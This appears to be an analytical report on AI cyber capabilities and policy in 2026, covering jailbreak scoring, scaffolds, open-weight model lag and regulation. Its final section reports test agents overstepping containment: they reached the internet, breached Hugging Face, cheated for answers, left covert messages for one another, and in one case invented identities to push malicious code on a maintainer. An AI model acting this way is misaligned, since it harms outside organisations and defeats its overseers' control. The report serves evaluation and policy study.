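A severity score depends on evidence that the jailbreak worked, and automated tests can misjudge this. In the first of two experiments, Riegler and colleagues had five copies of a very small model generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model from the other company judged whether each attack had succeeded. One of the researchers then read every answer the judge had counted as a success and kept only those with specific, usable instructions for causing harm.

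| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the judge model | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content according to the human reader | 45.8% | 0% |
| Harmful according to two automated graders with a published rubric | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |

Claude's 40% jailbreak rate came largely from well-organised refusals, which the judge often scored as compliance. A buyer who rejected every model with a rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the much larger difference in what they gave an attacker.

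One person made the human judgements in a single pass and kept no record of the individual decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the automated graders found a gap in the same direction, so that person's judgement alone is unlikely to have produced it. Both models were also out of date by mid-2026. A refusal rate such as OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra is also limited, because it does not measure how useful the remaining answers would be.

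### Nine flaws with the pipeline, none without it

The second experiment tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program of about 550 lines, which contained nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless passages designed to set off false alarms. Inside a full pipeline, which took about four minutes on an ordinary laptop, the model found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, it found none that a crash could confirm. Working alone, it located two flaws and correctly named the type of only one.

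The perfect score of nine mostly shows that the researchers' revisions worked, because they took the pipeline through five versions while testing it on these same flaws. An early version scored 100% only because it was reading the answers from comments in the source code.

The difference between the two results is more informative. Measured by crash verification, the unaided model found no flaws and the full pipeline found nine. The model and the target were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference. An official who attributed all nine flaws to the model and restricted it would leave the parts of the pipeline that contributed most to the result freely available.

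Riegler and colleagues argue that tuning did not create this gap, because no amount of work on the scaffold would make the unaided model find the flaws. They are right that tuning does not explain why the unaided model found none, but it did help the pipeline find nine, and the pipeline would probably find a smaller share of the flaws in an unfamiliar program. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scaffold mattered than of how much it would matter elsewhere.

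The distance also does not measure what the model added to the pipeline. To measure that directly, the researchers would have had to run the full pipeline without the model. Their breakdown suggests that the model added almost nothing, since pattern-matching and hand-made test inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the pipeline also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. A much larger model might have found all nine without help, but the experiment used only one size of model. The researchers do not claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

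### The same model in other scaffolds

AgentFlow, a 2026 system that automatically searches for better scaffolds, provides evidence from more capable models. According to Riegler and colleagues' summary of that work, publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, a difference far too large to be chance.

The spread compares the worst scaffold with the best, so a few badly built ones could account for much of it. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks working on a scaffold that was presumably already decent and gained nearly ten percentage points. An evaluator choosing between two good scaffolds should expect a difference closer to that. Still, a score published without a description of its scaffold could come from anywhere in the range.

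AgentFlow also improved a scaffold for an open-weight model and found ten previously unknown flaws in a production browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. Two of them allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, so it does not show that such flaws can be found with little computing power.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton study from May 2025, examined how much attackers could improve an agent on a fixed computing budget, which they could spend on adapting the agent beforehand or on running it during the task. On capture-the-flag tasks, even a fairly low budget produced a significant improvement, especially where a failed attempt did not change the target and the agent could start again.

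The study also criticised the common practice of modelling a persistent attacker by running an unchanged agent *k* times and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time. If the attacker first improves the agent so that its chance is 10%, that figure rises to 65%. In the experiments, basic refinement of the agent's instructions worked better than repeated attempts. The agents of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed, but an evaluator who only repeats the same run will still underestimate an attacker who adapts.

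### Who should assess the whole system

If capability depends on the scaffold as well as the model, the model's developer cannot measure all of it. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever assembles a system should assess it, because they control how the parts work together and can foresee what they will do. The duty would fall on those who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that build models into products, and testers working for buyers.

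Developers would still have to publish their scores as minimums, along with the test conditions, and keep monitoring the models they host. For open-weight models, they would need to complete this work before release, because they have no control afterwards. Outside evaluators would need enough access and money to try scaffolds that the developer had not thought of.

In June, this would have given both Anthropic and Amazon's researchers a duty. Because the researchers chose the model, the prompts and the task, they would have had to give officials a comparison with other public models along with the finding. Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from the result, made that comparison itself.

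Some European laws already tie responsibility to control. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of the finished product, including any open-source components. But Riegler and colleagues find that someone who only builds a scaffold may not fit any of the AI Act's roles, which are provider, deployer, importer and distributor.

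| Possible source of a duty | Why it may not cover the scaffold's builder |
|---|---|
| Placing a system on the market or putting it into service | The builder may use the scaffold only for internal tests |
| Substantially modifying a high-risk system | The starting point may be an open-weight general-purpose model that does not count as a high-risk system |
| Modifying a general-purpose model | The Commission's guidance looks for about a third of the original training compute, and a scaffold uses none |
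| Integrating a general-purpose model into a product | The duties are light and mostly concern sharing information |

A regulator might interpret one of these rules broadly enough to apply. The gap for internal tests still matters because their results can affect decisions outside the company. Amazon's report reached the White House two days after Fable 5's release and contributed to a worldwide shutdown the next day.

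The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust against manipulation but does not define "robust" in measurable terms. If regulators defined it by raw jailbreak rates, they could penalise a model for its well-organised refusals. They have some time to choose a better definition, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI assess models and that the US export-control bureau restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. The government would publish a severity threshold in advance, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day suspension, but a written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to contest. The proposal would require expanding CAISI, which is underfunded and has no confirmed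 director. It would also have to protect voluntary reports, because companies may stop sharing findings that could be used against them.

### Objections to the proposal

Riegler and colleagues accept that one small program is a narrow basis for a general rule, and they call the experiment a case study. Their argument relies on the experiment's agreement with AgentFlow's results and with the June dispute. They suggest next testing whether the pipeline can find known flaws in older versions of real software, which would show whether it works on code that wasn't written for the test.

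Another objection is that restricting a model gives defenders time even if it cannot contain the capability permanently. The researchers agree, but think the time is short because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks within weeks. That comparison uses narrow tasks on which both models did well. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench was much larger, so restricting it probably gave defenders more time against exploit development than the researchers think.

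Restrictions may also stop the typical attacker, who could not build an effective scaffold around a weaker model. Riegler and colleagues reply that the policy targets states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a published scaffold. The first point is incomplete because expected harm depends on the number of attackers as well as their skill, so keeping out many unskilled people has some value even if a few skilled groups get through. The second point is stronger because a published scaffold can give unskilled attackers the capability of skilled ones.

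The researchers' argument can also support restrictions, because limiting access is a reasonable precaution if a developer cannot know what others will get out of its model. They concede this and treat assessing the system as an addition to restricting the model.

Finally, attackers will not assess their own systems or report the results. The proposal does not depend on their cooperation, because it is meant to make the figures used by governments and buyers more accurate. The proposal would be hard to enforce even among legitimate companies, since a scaffold is ordinary software that anyone with the skill can write and share. Regulators could start with figures submitted to support an order, a purchase or a certificate, because in those cases they can refuse a score submitted without its scaffold and baseline.

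## Open-weight models, where access cannot be controlled

In June 2026 Anthropic could cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. From July, both offered each new flagship model as an online service first and published its weights soon afterwards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for instance, announced a model that customers could use at once and promised the weights by 4 November.

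| Model | Developer | First available | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Promised by 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | About two weeks later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 24 October 2026 | November |

### What an assessment has to leave out

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban accounts, filter requests, improve safeguards in response to attacks or withdraw the model. An assessor has to leave all of these controls out of the assessment, even if the developer still uses them on its own service. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai screens risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitors the model's work. An attacker can avoid both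 by running a copy elsewhere. The copy still has the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model, but users can remove them cheaply.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use its full capability and train it further, so the relevant figure is the model's capability with its safeguards removed. An assessment of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, has to consider at least four kinds of user, who get different amounts of help.

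Hardware still limits who can run these models privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has. Many attackers would have to rent machines or use a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing. A well-funded group could buy its own machines and avoid that risk.

The lack of outside control also helps legitimate users. They can keep their data private, and no developer or government can withdraw a model they already hold, whereas Anthropic's customers had model access withdrawn in June. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

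### How far behind the open-weight models were in July

AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks and comparing the release dates of models that did about equally well. It used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

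On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. This result sets the upper end of AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. AISI gives less weight to results from simulated networks because it has few of them, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

The estimate is coarse because AISI can match an open-weight model only to existing closed models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so the difference between four months and seven is one step between Claude releases. The estimate also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older and not itself at the frontier.

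AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. The table uses the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

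| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only on targets that the weaker model can sometimes beat. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it did little to tune them.

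### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined Kimi K3 when Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned release date.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
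| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The closed models' average of 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. It completed one attack on The Last Ones, so its true rate there could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more reliable evidence that it was behind.

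CAISI also combines benchmarks into an overall cyber score, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's overall score has a wider confidence interval than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited the tests that the two institutes could run. ExploitBench covers only exploit development in one browser engine, so the score is a weak guide to the model's other cyber skills.

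The institutes tested the closed models with safeguards disabled, which is the right way to compare the models themselves but exaggerates the difference between what the public can get from each. Most versions of Fable 5 redirect blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whose score in Anthropic's launch test amounts to about 35% of the benchmark's markers. Kimi K3's 32% is close to that, although the two teams may have scored the benchmark differently. The closed models' large lead may therefore almost disappear for someone who cannot bypass safeguards and has no trusted access.

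Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that the gap between open and closed models is "real but narrowing". They also point out that attacking a weakly defended company network from start to finish no longer requires a closed model.

### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, whereas Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from general improvements. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own scores for the model.

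| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little, because its lead is under one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and Epoch AI suspects that scores of about 83% are near the benchmark's practical limit. Its ExploitBench score is more informative. Z.ai more than doubled that score in two months by further training the same base model, but it remained more than 20 points below the scores of the best closed models.

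Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios reported that a tiered programme gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, however, lists paid subscriptions and an API among the ways to use the model before the weights were released. Z.ai clearly did withhold a copy that users could run without Z.ai's filters. It acknowledged that after the release it could not control how people used or modified the model.

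On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a disclosure site and said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, in software that included the Linux kernel and VMware and Apache projects. The total covers several models, so it does not measure GLM-5.3's ability. Its value as evidence also depends on how many of the flaws people have confirmed. In the original CyberGym research, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine zero-days, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

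In outside tests, GLM-5.3 generally performed much better than earlier open-weight models but not as well as the best closed models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave the model 13 long attack scenarios, and that it refused none and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in an earlier version of the test.

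Irregular also found that memorised code can make some scores unreliable. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code from training. Remembering the original code helps a model spot a planted change, but it would not help an attacker find a flaw that was always there. GLM-5.3 also reproduced remembered code after Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Closed models draw on memorised code too, so their scores can have the same problem.

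GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone removed them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in defending its own restrictions. But Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's researchers met no safeguards when they used it to attack Firefox.

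### What two weeks can achieve

Two weeks is very short compared with the time repairs take. Anthropic's figures for open-source software allow a generous estimate of the share of flaws fixed in that time. If every fix Anthropic knew of by 2 November was for a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers fixed 39% of those early-reported flaws in 164 days. At a constant rate, they would fix about 4% in two weeks.

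Users must then install the fixes. If half of the machines still without a fix receive it every 43 days, as in the earlier calculation from Verizon's data, even a fix that was ready on the day of the announcement would have reached only about 20% of them by the time the weights came out 14 days later.

The delay could be more useful to partners that own the code they repair. Firefox and Chrome ship weekly updates, so their makers could have released finished fixes twice during the delay. These organisations can already repair software quickly, and only those on Z.ai's list had early access.

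A short delay before releasing the weights is better suited to testing the model than to repairing software worldwide. It lets outsiders examine the model, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, while the developer can still change it or keep the weights private. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due and too late to affect their release. Z.ai's precautionary delay was only about three days longer than the 11 days Moonshot had left between offering Kimi K3 and the date it set for releasing the weights.

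Z.ai mainly argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only to organisations that a few closed developers approve. This argument for releasing the model does not depend on the delay, and it has some force because volunteer maintainers may struggle to qualify for trusted access. But releasing a tool to everyone at once removes the head start that helps defenders in Landolt and colleagues' model.

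### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a model from June

Before releasing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability, according to Maier (2026). Unlike an outside filter, this change is present in every copy of the weights, although someone could try to train the skill back in.

The reduction did not stop the model from attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same scaffold without internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi refused nothing. A successful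 run cost about $42.

One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with up-to-date machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to tell which model is better. But the result shows that a model anyone can download sometimes defeats a network with standard protections, at least when nobody is monitoring it.

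| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Leading models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4.5 months, or 5 to the weights |

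AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Together, the estimates support a gap of roughly four to seven months throughout the second half of 2026, but they do not show that it is still shrinking.

### How long a restriction can help

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Open-weight models therefore limit what a developer gains by restricting a closed model, because attackers can use an open-weight model of equal ability once one appears.

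Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived", and GLM-5.3's weights were due less than five months after the restriction began. Barry's index suggests that the head start lasted longer, because it places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. If the head start ended when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, it lasted about seven months, until early November. Even that date is slightly earlier than Anthropic forecast in June, when it expected many companies to have comparable models in six to twelve months.

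By the generous estimate of repair speed, open-source maintainers would fix about 31% of reported flaws during a four-month lead and 48% during a seven-month lead. The actual position was worse because new reports came in faster than maintainers fixed flaws. A longer restriction would have given maintainers more time only if it had also delayed the open-weight models.

Withholding a model might lengthen the lag before open-weight models catch up, because it denies rivals the model's answers. This depends on whether distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, speeds up open-weight development. Some developers are suspected of distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request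 for comment. Mythos Preview is not a clean test of whether withholding lengthens the lag, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, only nine weeks later.

Attackers also gain less capability from jailbreaking a closed model once an equally capable open-weight model is available. On AISI's three new ranges, jailbreaking Fable 5 would now add little to what Kimi K3.1 Pro offers, though it could still add a lot on other tasks.

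### Where closed models keep their lead

The evidence also supports a more favourable view of restriction, because closed models are still ahead on the most difficult attacks, which may include the most damaging ones. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run that finished. Kimi K3 achieved no full code execution on ExploitBench, when the best closed models averaged 20 of 41. GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment but failed against Chrome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests, based on the Kimi K3 results, that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat.

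A steady lag is compatible with both views. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months and open-weight models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open-weight models can. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and a lag of four to seven months, this ratio is between 1.8 and 2.8. At any time, some attacks are therefore possible only with a closed model, but each becomes possible with an open-weight model within a few months. Restricting access to closed models protects a target for longer if its owners keep improving its security. If a hospital network stays the same for years, restriction protects it only until open-weight models can attack it too.

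In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that the less capable open model matters more. He says most cybercrime is not held up by any single difficult task, so a private AI agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could change cybercrime more than a restricted model that excels at the hardest ones. This fits Woodward and Rogoyski's observation that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. Saxe's argument is weaker for well-defended targets such as a power grid's control systems, where the most advanced skills may decide whether an attack succeeds.

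It is uncertain how long closed models will keep their lead on the hardest targets. In July, AISI said its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached their level on three ranges. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a model of equal ability would be available to download between January and April 2027.

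## Test agents that attacked outside systems

Developers and evaluators use the strongest closed models before customers can, often with the safeguards switched off. Their test environments are therefore deployment systems too, with their own tools, access rules and monitoring. In July 2026, AI agents running in two such environments, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked outside organisations without being told to.

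### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet.

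Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave each other messages inside the software service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. Greenblatt (2026), an outside researcher who helped investigate, counts about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July.

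The agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks, and broke in using leaked credentials and more unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model got its answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores. Without this check, OpenAI's version would also have counted a stolen answer as a success.

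| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Monitoring flags unusual network activity; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume on a rebuilt service |
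| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. They had also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI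 found no effect on its own customers' data, but the agents had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. A few smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved, though a different model from the same family had regained administrator access to the software service on 19 July.

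OpenAI has since cut the network access of its research systems. It now requires a monitor to read the model's written reasoning whenever a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or tests. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when OpenAI had an alert but let the test continue.

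### AISI's agents and an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let them download tools, so they did not have to break through any containment to reach outside systems. It had not told them to stay off the rest of the internet or to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

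In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code. A student in Texas had warned them about it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

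Some instructions contained mistakes that led the agents to believe they could not finish the exercise without going outside it. These mistakes cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

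On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

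The timing is uncomfortable for AISI because it had published its study of cheating only a week before the alert. In that study, a model given an impossible task tried to reach AISI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed its incident on the day the study was published. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is adding controls over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work on 1 October. By 10 November it was running cyber ranges again, testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without internet access.

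Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a third, simpler failure, in which OpenAI models being tested by Irregular had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. Anthropic had disclosed a similar case the week before. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. When a developer supplies the model and another firm supplies the network, each may assume the other is handling containment.

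### Whether earlier tests had foreseen the attack

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack should not have surprised anyone, even if the details were hard to predict. The attack needed at least three previously unknown flaws and a long chain of steps. By July, frontier models had already done comparable things on exploit benchmarks and AISI's ranges, and Irregular had watched GPT-5.6 Sol find zero-days in widely used products.

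The argument is persuasive about the models' ability, because all of those results came before the disclosure. But Epoch AI collected them the day after it, and in hindsight it is easy to select the measures that pointed the right way. Epoch AI also doesn't claim that the benchmarks, which showed the models could carry out such an attack if asked, predicted that they would attack a real company unasked. The best earlier evidence about that was AISI's cheating study.

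The attack on Hugging Face still adds evidence to the scores because Hugging Face, unlike AISI's ranges, was a working company with a security team. The agents got a long way into its systems before the team found and stopped them. Both facts matter to an organisation judging its own risk.

The agents also shared what they learned. A normal benchmark scores each agent alone on a separate task, so it would not measure what a thousand agents can achieve by pooling credentials and discoveries. An attacker could arrange such cooperation on purpose.

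There are also two reasons to discount the result. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy, and part of the attack route depended on credentials that Hugging Face users had already exposed. AISI's incident is weaker evidence of hacking ability because the most serious attempts failed. But it shows a model trying to manipulate real people, which narrow tasks and simulated networks don't normally measure.

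### A test with a forbidden shortcut

To test whether its models would repeat the behaviour, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a service outside the assigned target. Reaching this copy took about as much work as solving one of the easier tasks. A well-behaved model should leave the copy alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

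GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the planted target in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI does not give the number of runs in its discussion of the result, but a rate of 1.3% is possible only with at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, Astra's true rate of attacking the planted target under these conditions is therefore very likely below 5%.

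The difference between the two models is too large to be chance. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets like these, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result suggests that this training carried over to a new situation. The test used only two planted services and one kind of task, so it does not show how far the training carries over. Astra also often discussed in its written reasoning whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

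AISI tested Astra in a different situation, with much less reassuring results. It simulated a difficult cyber evaluation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, so Astra could not reach any real systems.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | Compared with earlier OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: planted services beside the target | None | Less often (GPT-5.6 Sol: about 56%) |
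| AISI: instructions silent about the internet | 60 of 499 (12%) | More often |
| AISI: instructions that more clearly ruled out the internet | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | – |

In AISI's simulation, Astra did much of what Mythos 5 had done in July, including creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. The two tests therefore rank Astra and its predecessors in opposite orders. Astra may have learned to leave the surrounding test equipment alone without learning to leave the wider internet alone. If so, OpenAI's result of zero covers only one kind of boundary.

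Astra may also have attacked because it had correctly worked out that the network was fake. It often considered this in its reasoning, but AISI does not yet know how much the suspicion influenced its actions. If it did attack for this reason, the result would be weaker evidence about real networks, but the behaviour would still not be safe. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of scope.

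### Whether production safeguards would have prevented the attack

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards in its products at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". This implies that a model under test poses a different risk from the same model on sale. The claim rests on tests that OpenAI ran after the incident, some of which its technical report calls preliminary. The heading in that report makes a weaker claim, that the safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe.

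The filters that screen customers' requests would probably have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work, which is good evidence that an ordinary customer could not have started the same agents. But the filters would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself, so they do not protect an evaluator who has to switch them off.

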